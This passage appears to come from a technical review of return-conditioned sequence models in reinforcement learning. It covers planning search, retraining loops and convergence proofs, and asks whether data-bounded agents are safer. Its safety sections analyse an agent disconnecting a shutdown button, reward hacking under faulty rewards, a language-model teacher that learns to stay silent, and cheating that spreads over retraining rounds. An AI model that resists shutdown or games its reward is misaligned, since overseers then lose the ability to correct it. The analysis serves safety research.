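Drawing candidate plans from the model's own probabilities reduces this risk, because the planner then rarely considers plans unlike the data. Janner and colleagues compare an unrestricted search for high predicted reward to a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, measured how much the restriction matters. Their Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP) compresses each three-step segment of behavior into one of 512 codes and searches over sequences of codes. It scores a plan of $M$ codes $z$ by

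$$\text{predicted return} + \alpha \ln \min\big(p(z \mid s),\, c^M\big).$$

When a plan's probability $p(z \mid s)$ is above the threshold $c^M$, the second term is constant, so only the predicted return affects how such plans rank. Below the threshold, a large $\alpha$ makes the penalty outweigh any predicted return.

On 12 locomotion datasets, TAP averaged 82.5. When Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so low that predicted return dominated, performance fell by 30.2 percent to about 58, slightly below the 60.4 of plain behavior cloning, which does no planning. When they set it so high that the planner always preferred the most probable plan, performance fell by 20.2 percent. The planner worked well for $c$ between 0.002 and 0.1. Such thresholds still allow stitching, because a switch between runs passes easily if the model gives it even odds.

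Two of their other tests support the same conclusion. Drawing codes uniformly, rather than in proportion to their learned probabilities, lowered performance by 37.9 percent even with the penalty. Using a separate code for every step raised the predicted returns but also increased the prediction errors, and the planner performed much worse.

Search can also do worse than cloning when the task is too hard for the model. On a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 20.1, compared with 36.7 for cloning and 51.9 for TAP. After training on expert hammering data, it scored 15.5, while cloning scored 125.6. Jiang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the very long token sequences that so many degrees of freedom require. Cloning avoids prediction errors of this kind because it doesn't predict the hand's future positions.

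### How search handles luck

Even a perfect model can mislead a planner if the planner treats chance events as choices. Take the sure 0.9 and the gamble that pays 1 one time in ten. Suppose the planner samples several futures for each action and follows the action with the best single future:

| Futures sampled per action | Probability of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.82 |
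| 10 | 65% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.10 |

In this example, more search makes the decision worse even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. The search finds a winning future, and the planner chooses actions as if it could select that future.

The Trajectory Transformer's standard settings avoid this mistake by predicting only the most probable next state, but this treats the most probable outcome as certain. If the gamble won 60 percent of the time, the planner would predict a return of 1, choose the gamble and average 0.6, although the safe action returns 0.9. TAP's codes represent actions and their results together, and Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method can handle random environments without changes.

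Tree search can represent the difference. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches over a transformer's predictions and adds a *chance node* after each decision to hold several sampled results. Averaging these results gives the gamble a value near 0.1, so the planner chooses the safe action. *Wall Street Tree Search* (2022) keeps the Trajectory Transformer's network but replaces its beam search with a risk-aware tree search.

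*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (2023) makes the broader claim that choosing a whole trajectory by optimization avoids the problem Paster and colleagues identified. Its planner, LEAP, looks for the trajectory with the lowest *energy*, a score assigned by the trained model. LEAP beat the Decision Transformer in both random environments tested. This only weakly supports the claim, because the Decision Transformer is already known to imitate lucky runs, and a single low-energy trajectory can still depend on a lucky event.

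### The effect of a larger search budget

The best measurements of how search depth affects performance come from TAP. Planning three steps ahead, the span of a single code, gave an average score of 71.9 on the locomotion datasets, compared with 82.5 for 15 steps. The three-step planner already had about half of the 15-step planner's lead over cloning. Jiang and colleagues warn that locomotion gives frequent rewards and may need little foresight. They cite an earlier study of the game-playing system MuZero, in which planning during play helped less in Atari than in board games.

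How the planner searched mattered more than how many plans it considered. A beam of 64 plans did slightly better than 2,048 complete plans sampled at random, and took less time. Janner and colleagues report that the Trajectory Transformer can use a narrower beam and a shorter planning horizon in many environments without affecting performance.

Time is often the tighter limit. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the Trajectory Transformer took 1.5 seconds to choose one action for Hopper and 32 seconds for the simulated hand. TAP took less than 0.05 seconds, fast enough for a real robot. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) uses a transformer to expand whole branches of a search tree in parallel instead of one step at a time. It ran up to 11 times as fast as MuZero in two simple environments and needed no more training experience.

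Faster search allows larger trees, but a larger tree does not correct the model's errors. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that its value estimates will not, in general, converge to the true values as the tree grows. *Meta-Adaptive Beam Search Planning for Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning Control of UAVs* (2026) describes a planner for a drone with a robot arm, in which a learned policy adjusts the width and depth of the search in flight to balance accuracy against computing time. The search ranks action sequences entirely by a critic's estimates, so searching deeper cannot reveal which actions the critic overrates.

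## Retraining on the model's own attempts

A return-conditioned model trained on a fixed log is limited to the behavior in that log. The limit rises if the model acts, adds its runs to the log with the returns they actually earned, and trains again. Some runs will beat the old best by chance. The next round's training data then include those higher returns, so the user can ask the model for them.

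### How the ceiling rises

Take the cart whose return is 10 times its throttle up to 0.8 and zero above that. Its log stops at a throttle of 0.5 and a return of 5. Suppose the actual throttle differs from the model's choice by −0.1, 0 or +0.1, equally often, and the user always commands the best return in the log:

| Round | Command | Throttles tried | Returns | Best return in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
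| 1 | 5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 7, 8, 0 | 8 |

After three rounds, the log contains the true optimum. The cart tips over once in round 4, but that run gets the label 0, so the model still selects a throttle of 0.8 when given a command of 8.

The improvement here comes from the new data. A model trained to imitate the best run from each round would improve just as fast without a return input. The return input also lets a user request lower returns, so the same model can still achieve a return of 3 when given that target.

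Retraining raises the average return only if the actions vary. If the throttle were always 0.5 and the measured return varied by a point either way, the log would soon contain a return of 6, but a command of 6 would select 0.5 again and the average would stay at 5. With no variation at all, every run would return 5 and the loop would never begin to improve. Larger variations in the actions raise the best return faster but tip the cart further past its limit. One safety proposal would deliberately keep the loop slow.

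New runs can also contain combinations of actions that the old log lacked. In the S–M–N–T example, suppose the model usually chooses N at S and the bad action at M, but at each state has a one-in-ten chance of choosing uniformly among the alternatives instead. Then one run in 200 takes the good action at M and earns 14, and another one in 200 takes the untried action and earns 24. Each of these returns becomes an ordinary label at S. As with the simulated runs of MBRCSL, this works only when the model departs from its usual choice at both S and M in the same run.

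### The Online Decision Transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built this loop around the Decision Transformer. They first train the model on recorded data and fill a buffer with the highest-return trajectories. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run one episode with a command of twice an expert's return.
2. Replace the oldest trajectory in the buffer with the new one.
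3. Relabel every step with the return-to-go that the run actually earned.
4. Make 300 training updates on samples from the buffer.

No run can earn twice an expert's return, so without relabeling, the model would learn that mediocre actions lead to impossible scores. In a test on Hopper, the version without relabeling quickly leveled off at a poor score.

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action, so it has no variation of its own to learn from. The online version outputs a normal distribution over actions and trains under a constraint:

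$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_\theta \ge \beta.$$

$H_\theta$ is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its actions are, averaged over 20 steps. The floor $\beta$ is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for Hopper. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. If the spread is equal in every dimension, this floor corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 for motor commands that range from −1 to 1. A version that predicted a single action instead of a distribution became unstable on Hopper, and its performance declined as it collected more data.

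The table gives D4RL scores from 2022 before and after 200,000 steps of new experience. IQL, the value-based method, received the same amount.

| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer, before → after | IQL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 67.0 → 97.5 | 63.8 → 66.8 |
| Walker medium-replay | 68.9 → 76.9 | 73.7 → 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.7 → 42.2 | 47.4 → 47.4 |
| Average of eight locomotion datasets | 69.4 → 75.6 | 74.0 → 74.7 |
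| AntMaze, small | 53.1 → 88.5 | 87.1 → 89.5 |
| AntMaze, small and diverse | 50.2 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 56.8 |

Hopper medium accounts for more than 60 percent of the total locomotion gain. The "before" scores come from models trained for 100,000 updates, but the online runs started from models trained for only 5,000 to 10,000, because longer pretraining seemed to hurt exploration. The difference between the "before" and "after" scores therefore doesn't measure one model's improvement. We also can't tell from D4RL scores whether the model beat the best recorded trajectory.

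On HalfCheetah, the retraining loop produced no improvement, although much better performance was possible. Soft actor-critic, a value-based method that started with no recorded data, reached 55.7 in the same number of steps. Random variation around a mediocre gait may rarely produce a much better run, whereas a value function can learn from a single good step.

Zheng and colleagues also chose the command differently from the cart example. They tried setting it to a percentile of the returns in the buffer, so that it rose as the data improved, but the fixed high command worked better on Hopper. Halving that command, which made it equal to an expert's return, lowered the Hopper medium score by less than two points.

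Retraining also reduced the command's effect. Before the online phase, Hopper's return rose with the command until the command reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, the return leveled off at a command of about 0.1. The model had gone from representing many policies to something close to a single good one, so almost any command produced the same behavior. All the new runs had come from one command, and the differences in their labels mostly reflected random variation within one policy.

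### When the loop fails to converge

Zheng and colleagues left open whether their procedure always settles on a good policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, proved that a closely related procedure does not always do so. In the loop they study, each command gives a goal $g$ and the number of steps $h$ allowed to reach it. The goal can be a total return if the state includes a running total of the rewards.

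With unlimited data, each round applies the Bayes formula to the runs of the previous round:

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) \;\propto\; \bar\pi_n(a \mid s,h)\; P_n(g \mid s,h,a).$$

Here $P_n$ is the chance of ending at $g$ after action $a$, and $\bar\pi_n$ is the model's average behavior over all the commands it received. Relabeling causes this averaging by replacing the intended goal with the achieved one. The model then has to relearn the difference between commands from the outcomes alone.

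Their example has one decision, two actions and two goals, which the user commands equally often. Each action reaches its own goal 60 percent of the time and the other goal 40 percent of the time. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Across both goals, this policy takes each action half the time, so if the loop starts from it, the next policy takes the matching action only 60 percent of the time. The success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent, and neither further rounds nor more data would raise it.

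Štrupl and colleagues prove that the retraining loop cannot approach the optimum whenever two goals require different final actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. The problem disappears when each action has a certain outcome, because an action that leads to the wrong goal then gets a probability of zero.

The failure depends on mixing commands. Suppose the user commands only success in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second example, where the better action succeeds nine times as often as the other, and each round's runs replace the old ones. The odds of the better action then grow ninefold per round, so its probability rises from 10 percent to 50, 90 and 98.8 percent, as it did under stronger guidance. But repeated retraining does not fix the choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble, because with a command of 1, the model takes the gamble in every new run.

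### When it converges

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loop reaches an optimal policy in deterministic environments. They also prove that after any fixed number of rounds, its success rate is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. From the second round on, a slight change in the environment may still change the policy abruptly. In some random environments, it can also change the success rate abruptly.

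The limit of endless retraining is harder to analyze. For the basic loop, the 2025 results require special conditions, such as a deterministic counterpart of the environment with only one optimal policy. They become general if each round mixes the new policy with a small share $\epsilon$ of uniformly random actions, which is similar but not identical to the entropy floor of the Online Decision Transformer. The random actions also keep the model from always acting optimally. With four actions, one of them best, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model can take the best action at most 92.5 percent of the time. A smaller $\epsilon$ raises this limit, but the guarantee then requires an environment even closer to deterministic.

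These theorems provide little information about how much retraining raises the best return a model can achieve. In them, an optimal policy is one that fulfills its commands as reliably as possible, and the distribution of commands stays fixed, so someone still has to ask for a high return. The proofs also assume a finite environment and unlimited samples, so any return the first policy could produce is already in the first round's data. In practice, the loop is useful largely because the first log is too small to contain the rare good runs.

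Štrupl and colleagues also show that if the loop trains only on runs that fulfilled their commands, it becomes reward-weighted regression, an older method that had already been proven to converge to the optimum with unlimited data. In the two-goal example, the probability of the matching action would rise from 50 percent to 60, 69 and 77 percent, and eventually to 100. Discarding failures therefore avoids the error that relabeling causes. But it would leave the Online Decision Transformer with no data, because none of its runs can meet the command.

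### RECAP and π\*0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied a related loop to real robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RECAP and uses it to train a *vision-language-action* model, which turns camera images and a written task into arm movements. The model is conditioned on a short text input that marks an action's advantage as positive or negative, rather than on a return.

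A separate network estimates the advantage by predicting how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for runs that fail. Suppose it predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. Data with an advantage above a threshold count as positive. The threshold is set for each task, usually so that about 40 percent of the new robot data qualify. At run time, the model always receives the positive label.

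The training set combines human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by an operator who takes over during an attempt. Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive because they assume that experts correct well. They then retrain both networks on everything collected for the task and have the robot attempt it again.

The value network allows some stitching, although it learns from completed runs and uses no Bellman backup. In the S–M–N–T log, the average return from S, M and N is 5 in each case. The one-step advantage is 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 for the move to M and 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 for the move to N. With a threshold of 2, the move to M counts as positive and the move to N does not. The good action at M also counts as positive, so the model earns 14. If the advantage instead used the rewards from the rest of each run, the move to M would get −1 and the move to N would get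 +1, and the model would earn 6. As in the Q-learning Decision Transformer, the stitching comes from the value estimate.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. They mainly measured *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. Compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, the final model more than doubled throughput on espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry.

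Some of the improvement on other tasks came from human corrections, but two laundry tests used none, although people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In the first, retraining on two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput on T-shirts and shorts by 50 percent. In the second, retraining on two rounds of 600 attempts taught the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which it did successfully 97 percent of the time.

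On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP's conditioning with two other ways of training on the same robot data. One was advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight, and the other was PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly towards higher rewards. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, which suggests that labeling poor actions works better than largely ignoring them. But the other two methods started from a model whose pretraining had not included advantage labels, so part of RECAP's lead may come from its starting point.

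RECAP achieves more successes per hour and a higher success rate than a model that imitates the human demonstrations. The experiments do not show whether it also outperforms the operators who gave those demonstrations, because every comparison is between models. A direct test would time the operators on the same tasks, with the same robot arms and the same definition of success.

Exploration remains a weak point because new solutions come only from randomness in the policy and human interventions, and Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy for this reason. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on more structured exploration for this kind of robot model, describes RECAP in the same two parts, a value function and supervised learning conditioned on the advantage.

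## Whether a data-bounded agent is a safer agent

Search, value estimates and retraining can all raise the return a model achieves, but a designer might leave them out on purpose. The argument that a plain return-conditioned model is safer has four premises:

1. The model reproduces behavior from its training data.
2. Harmful strategies are absent from those data, or rare.
3. The commanded return stays within the range of the data.
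4. No other part of the system searches for higher returns.

If all four conditions hold, the model acts as the people in the recordings did in their better runs. The designer then doesn't have to list everything the agent should avoid. People who tidy a room rarely knock over vases, so a model trained on their runs will rarely do so either, even if the reward includes no penalty for it. The model also doesn't act in the real environment during offline training, so it cannot cause damage there while it is learning.

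These premises are about behavior, but a data-bounded agent is limited only in the return it earns. A cleaning robot could earn a lower return than in any recorded run and still break more vases than were broken in any of them. Showing that a model can't exceed the best return in its data is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

### A limit on rare events

The first three premises lead to an exact result. Suppose an agent picks a whole trajectory at random from the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest returns. Let $T$ be the event that a trajectory belongs to this top fraction, and let $B$ be any bad event, such as a broken vase. Then

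$$P(B \mid T) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} \le \frac{P(B)}{\alpha},$$

because $B$ and $T$ cannot occur together more often than $B$ occurs. If a bad event happens in one run in a million and $\alpha$ is 1/1000, its probability rises to at most one in a thousand. An event that never happens in the data keeps a probability of zero. Nobody has to identify the event in advance or measure it.

The probability reaches this limit when every bad run is also a top run. This is likely when the bad behavior, such as cheating, is a way to get a high score.

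When the user commands one exact return, $\alpha$ is the return coverage. Commanding a return that 10 percent of runs achieved can make a bad event at most ten times as likely as in the training data. If only one run in 100,000 achieved it, the event can become up to 100,000 times as likely, and if no run did, there is no limit. Rare commands weaken this safety guarantee as well as the performance guarantees.

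Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent and called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to win money on the stock market. An agent that maximizes its winnings might cause a market crash along the way.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee using the reward $U$ that the designer wrote down and an unstated part $I$ that the designer also cares about. Suppose $I$ is never positive and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ points on average because of it. An agent that draws from the top fraction $\alpha$ then satisfies

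$$\mathbb{E}[U + I] \ge \mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{\alpha}.$$

Taylor also proved that for any other strategy that uses only demonstrated actions, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

The condition on $I$ is important. Suppose half of the demonstrations each do 1,000 points of unrecorded harm and the other half each do 1,000 points of unrecorded good. The average is zero, so $k = 0$. But if the written reward ranks the harmful half higher, an agent that draws from the top half does 1,000 points of harm every time. Carey proves that when $I$ has no upper or lower limit, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

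The result also depends on the distribution the agent draws from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. If many of the actions in the distribution are harmful, drawing from it gives little protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis, but they draw from all outcomes with equal probability, so human behavior does not keep them close to ordinary conduct.

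In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on human play in three games with faulty rewards. Each quantilizer imitated only the top percentage of human runs, ranked by the faulty reward. In a version of Hopper, for example, the true goal was to move forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents by the true measure in all three games. Only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1 percent of Hopper runs, clearly beat plain cloning, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain cloning. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from imitating people, and selecting their best runs added little.

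### Acting one step at a time

The limit applies to whole trajectories, but a return-conditioned model chooses one action at a time. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment if each reward received is subtracted from the commanded return and the behavior policy has no memory. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' proof implies that an ideal model then reproduces the trajectories that earned the commanded return, in their original proportions.

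Selecting the top fraction of actions at each step can cause far more harm than selecting the top fraction of whole runs. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each step one recorded action in ten continues it, so the whole plan occurs once in 10 billion runs. If the harmful action has the highest return at every step, an agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each step carries out the plan every time, while one that picks from the top tenth of whole runs does so at most once in a billion runs. Methods that set a new high command at each step carry a similar risk, because the user no longer knows how rare the whole run was in the data.

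Chance events can also push an agent past the limit, even when the command falls normally. Suppose a delivery robot makes two-leg runs and usually earns 5 points per leg. In one run in 100, a blocked road reduces the first leg's reward to 0. In one run in 10,000, the recorded driver took a reckless shortcut on the second leg and earned 10 points for that leg.

About 99 percent of these runs returned 10. With a command of 10, the limit therefore allows the shortcut in only about one run in 10,000. But if the road is blocked, the robot earns nothing on the first leg and its command stays at 10. The shortcut is the only recorded way to earn 10 on the second leg, so the model takes it. This happens in one run in a hundred, about a hundred times as often as the limit allows. Lowering the command after bad luck would prevent this, but the standard procedure lowers it only by the rewards received.

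### Harmless parts that make a harmful whole

A model can also cause harm by combining parts of different runs that were each safe. Suppose two hospital wards record how they give a painkiller, with 5 points for each dose because it relieves pain:

| Ward | Morning | Afternoon | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dose, reward 5 | no dose, reward 0 | 5 |
| B | no dose, reward 0 | dose, reward 5 | 5 |

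Two doses on the same day would be dangerous, but this never happens in the data. Now suppose the wards supply equal numbers of runs and the model sees only the time of day, not whether the patient has already had a dose. The chance of an overdose depends on how the designer uses the data:

| Method | Chance of two doses |
|---|---|
| Repeating a whole recorded run | 0% |
| Return conditioning with a falling command of 5 | 0% |
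| Behavior cloning | 25% |
| Return conditioning, with the command reset to 5 in the afternoon | 50% |
| Value-based learning | 100% |

Lowering the commanded return as reward is collected prevents the overdose. After a morning dose the command falls to 0, so the model selects no dose in the afternoon. A value backup instead values the morning dose at 5 + 5 = 10 by adding the value of an afternoon dose, so the best stitched policy is to give both doses, which is the overdose.

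Adding the morning dose to the state would fix this for any method restricted to recorded actions, since no run contains a second dose after a first, but the designer would have to know that the morning dose mattered. The inability to combine runs, which was a weakness in the maze tasks, protects the patient here.

### The shutdown button

Raymond D (2024), in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, argues that agents built from conditioned predictive models will not resist certain kinds of shutdown. *Corrigible* here means willing to accept correction or shutdown. In the example, Player 1 tries to score points, Player 2 can press a button that shuts Player 1 down, and Player 1 can disconnect the button.

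The best policy for scoring points is to disconnect the button as soon as possible. But Raymond D argues that if Player 1 rarely did this in the recorded games, a Decision Transformer will rarely do it either, even when conditioned on a high return. The model predicts what a successful player would do, and most of the successful players left the button connected.

A commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* objects that the result changes if Player 2 might press the button at every step. A score far above the recorded ones would then be very hard to reach with the button connected, so a model that generalizes well could work out that it should disconnect the button.

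The same problem can arise with a return that is in the data but rare. Suppose a game earns 1 point per step, and Player 2 has a 1 percent chance of pressing the button at each step, which ends the game. In one recorded game in a thousand, Player 1 disconnects the button at the start at no cost. If the user commands the highest possible score, the Bayes formula gives these results:

| Length of game | Full score with the button connected | Model disconnects the button |
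|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99% | 0.1% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 0.3% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 96% |

In the short game, shutdown is unlikely and the safety argument holds. In the longest game, almost all the players who got a full score had disconnected the button, so the model disconnects it too. The limit on rare events still applies, but it gives almost no protection because only about one game in a thousand reached a full score.

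If Player 1 had never disconnected the button in the data, an ideal model would never do so when asked for a return that the data covers. A model would have to extrapolate to disconnect it, and experiments on unseen returns suggest that a model's performance may plateau or collapse instead. The comment also points out that shutdowns may depend on Player 1's strategy. If Player 2 presses the button whenever Player 1 does something alarming, the high-scoring games that used alarming strategies are more likely to be ones in which Player 1 had disconnected the button.

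A designer can reduce the problem by capping the return. If every score of 100 or more counts as 100, the command no longer steers the model toward the rare games that lasted 1,000 steps. A low sampling temperature also helps when disconnecting the button is a rare choice, but in the longest game a low temperature would make the model disconnect the button even more often.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

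The limit on rare events depends on the probability that the agent's model assigns to a bad event, which may differ from the event's frequency in human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap in a related method, in which a reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward while staying close to a model that imitates people.

The agent measures its closeness to the imitator by the *KL divergence*, which is how strongly, on average, the agent's actions indicate that they came from the agent rather than the imitator. Language-model training often uses the same measure. If an agent draws from the top fraction $\alpha$ of the imitator's runs, its KL divergence from the imitator is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, measured in *nats*. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows as much selection as keeping only the top run in about 22,000.

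The problem arises in new situations. A careful imitator should admit that it doesn't know what people would do in them, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An agent that searches for reward can then choose those actions at a small cost in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and prefers those with shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

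1. Take any explanation of the recorded behavior.
2. Add an instruction to switch to a reward-maximizing policy after some event that has never happened.
3. The altered explanation fits the existing data equally well, because the event has not happened yet.
4. If the extra instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered explanation keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.

An agent can therefore follow the reward-maximizing policy after the event while staying within about $\Delta$ bits of the imitator. More data don't remove this possibility, because they only rule out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly.

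In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator, the model whose behavior the teacher had to stay close to. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher could diverge from the imitator by up to 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently.

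Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. Staying silent after that added very little, because the imitator also assigned a high probability to a silent teacher staying silent. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, empty responses were at least as common, although the average KL divergence per word was lower. A limit per word can therefore hide a permanent change in behavior. Another language model that compared conversations rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

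Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment supports parts of their theory but doesn't confirm all of it, because current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Their agent also had an optimizer that searched for gaps in the imitator, which the fourth premise excludes. A return-conditioned model has no separate optimizer, but a very rare command can favor the same gaps. If the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to an action that nobody would take, a command with a coverage of one in a thousand could make that action almost certain.

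The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the imitator gives it 0. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the agent asks for help.

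This method restores the limit for actions that the person would never take. It also requires someone to be available to help, although the chance of a request falls towards zero over time. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test.

### Mistakes outside the data

A model can do harm through incompetence, without following any harmful strategy. For example, careful people keep away from the edge of a shelf, so recordings of them contain few examples of what to do when a vase is about to fall. If the model makes a small error and bumps the shelf, it has little to imitate. If the chance of such an error is 0.1 percent at each step, about 63 percent of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one.

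Removing bad runs from the data can make an agent less safe. A run in which a robot nearly dropped a vase may be the only one that shows how to catch it. Filtering for high returns or low damage removes that example of recovery along with the mistake.

An unfamiliar command adds to this risk, since it can make a network produce actions unlike any in the data. Capping the command at the highest recorded return removes this source of risk but doesn't keep the model in familiar states. The safety argument therefore holds only if the data is broad and includes examples of recovery, and the agent has some way to stop or ask for help when the state is unfamiliar.

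### Commanding a high return and a low cost

Research on safe reinforcement learning tests some of these ideas directly. In these tasks, each step has a reward and a separate *cost*, such as a penalty for moving too fast, and the average total cost must stay below a limit. A Constrained Decision Transformer takes two commands, one for the return and one for the total cost.

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why a user cannot reliably get good, safe behavior by commanding a high return and a low cost. Their theorem extends Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound to both commands. The bound keeps the same form up to a constant, but coverage now means the probability that a recorded run achieved both the commanded return and the commanded cost, which can be much lower than the probability of either one. If 10 percent of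 runs have a high return and 10 percent have a low cost, only one run in a thousand might have both. In the earlier 20-step example, this would raise the bound from 4.8 to about 400 points, ignoring the constant.

As stated, the theorem limits how far the cost can fall below the command, but a safety guarantee has to limit how far the cost can rise above it. The same reasoning should also give an upper limit, since it bounds the chance of missing the command in either direction.

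A cost command also differs from a cost limit. A user with a limit of 20 wants a cost of 20 or less, but a command of 20 selects behavior that cost 20. Bai and colleagues therefore add a cost penalty during training and give more weight to runs with high returns and low costs. They also add a learned value function to keep the model from becoming too cautious. They report a better balance of return and cost than earlier methods achieved. However, the value function weakens the first premise of the safety argument.

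*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its two commands through trials in the environment. It starts with a pair of commands known to be safe. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the cost of other pairs and how uncertain each prediction is. It tries a new pair only if even a pessimistic prediction keeps the cost within the limit. After exploring the safe pairs, it looks for the one with the highest return.

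The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy tried in this way has an average cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the commands and that the statistical model is accurate. The guarantee covers only the average, so a single run can still exceed the limit. The paper also states that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice.

The table summarizes its main tests on nine simulated movement tasks with a cost limit of 20. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the worst recorded run and 1 is the best.

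| Method | Tasks over the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer, standard commands | 2 of 9 | 0.72 |
| Same model, cautiously tuned commands | 0 of 9 | 0.74 |
| BCQ-Lag, value-based with a cost penalty | 8 of 9 | 0.78 |
| BEAR-Lag, value-based with a cost penalty | 6 of 9 | 0.38 |
| CPQ, value-based, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 1 of 9 | 0.00 |

Given the highest recorded return and the cost limit as its commands, the standard model exceeded the limit by 12 percent on one task and by 123 percent on another. Careful tuning fixed both failures with little loss of reward on average, so the problem in these tasks was mainly the user's choice of commands.

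Neither return-conditioned method averaged above the best recorded run on any task. BCQ-Lag scored 1.03 on HalfCheetah, slightly above the best run, but its cost was 27 times the limit. This is only one task, and the lead is no larger than the variation between training runs. Still, the comparison shows that a method can gain a little reward by greatly increasing the cost.

These tests cover only harm that the designer has measured. The limit on rare events also covers harm that nobody thought to measure, but its conditions are hard to meet. A designer could use both protections, tuning cautiously to control known harms and using moderate commands to limit the increase in unknown ones.

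### When the agent learns from its own runs

Retraining weakens the second premise because it adds the agent's own behavior to the data. A harmful strategy that the agent discovers by accident can then spread, at a rate that depends on the command.

Suppose the agent keeps its latest 10,000 runs and always draws its command from the top 5 percent of their returns. One run finds a way to cheat and gets the highest score. Only one of the top 500 runs contains the cheat, so an ideal model repeats it in 0.2 percent of its new runs. If each round replaces all the old runs, the number of runs that cheat grows as follows:

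| Round | Runs that cheat, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 |

People have some time to notice and remove the cheat, but they have to check the runs between rounds. Always keeping 5,000 human runs in the data would slow the growth from 20-fold to 10-fold per round but not stop it. If the user instead commands the highest recorded return, an ideal model cheats in every run of the next round, because the only recorded run with that return contains the cheat.

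A trained network might change faster or slower than these calculations suggest. It could generalize from a single cheat, especially if it already represents enough of the environment to capture why the cheat worked. But if it copies the top runs accurately, it should not suddenly abandon the behavior in the other 499. How fast it changes depends on how it learns, which needs to be tested by experiment.

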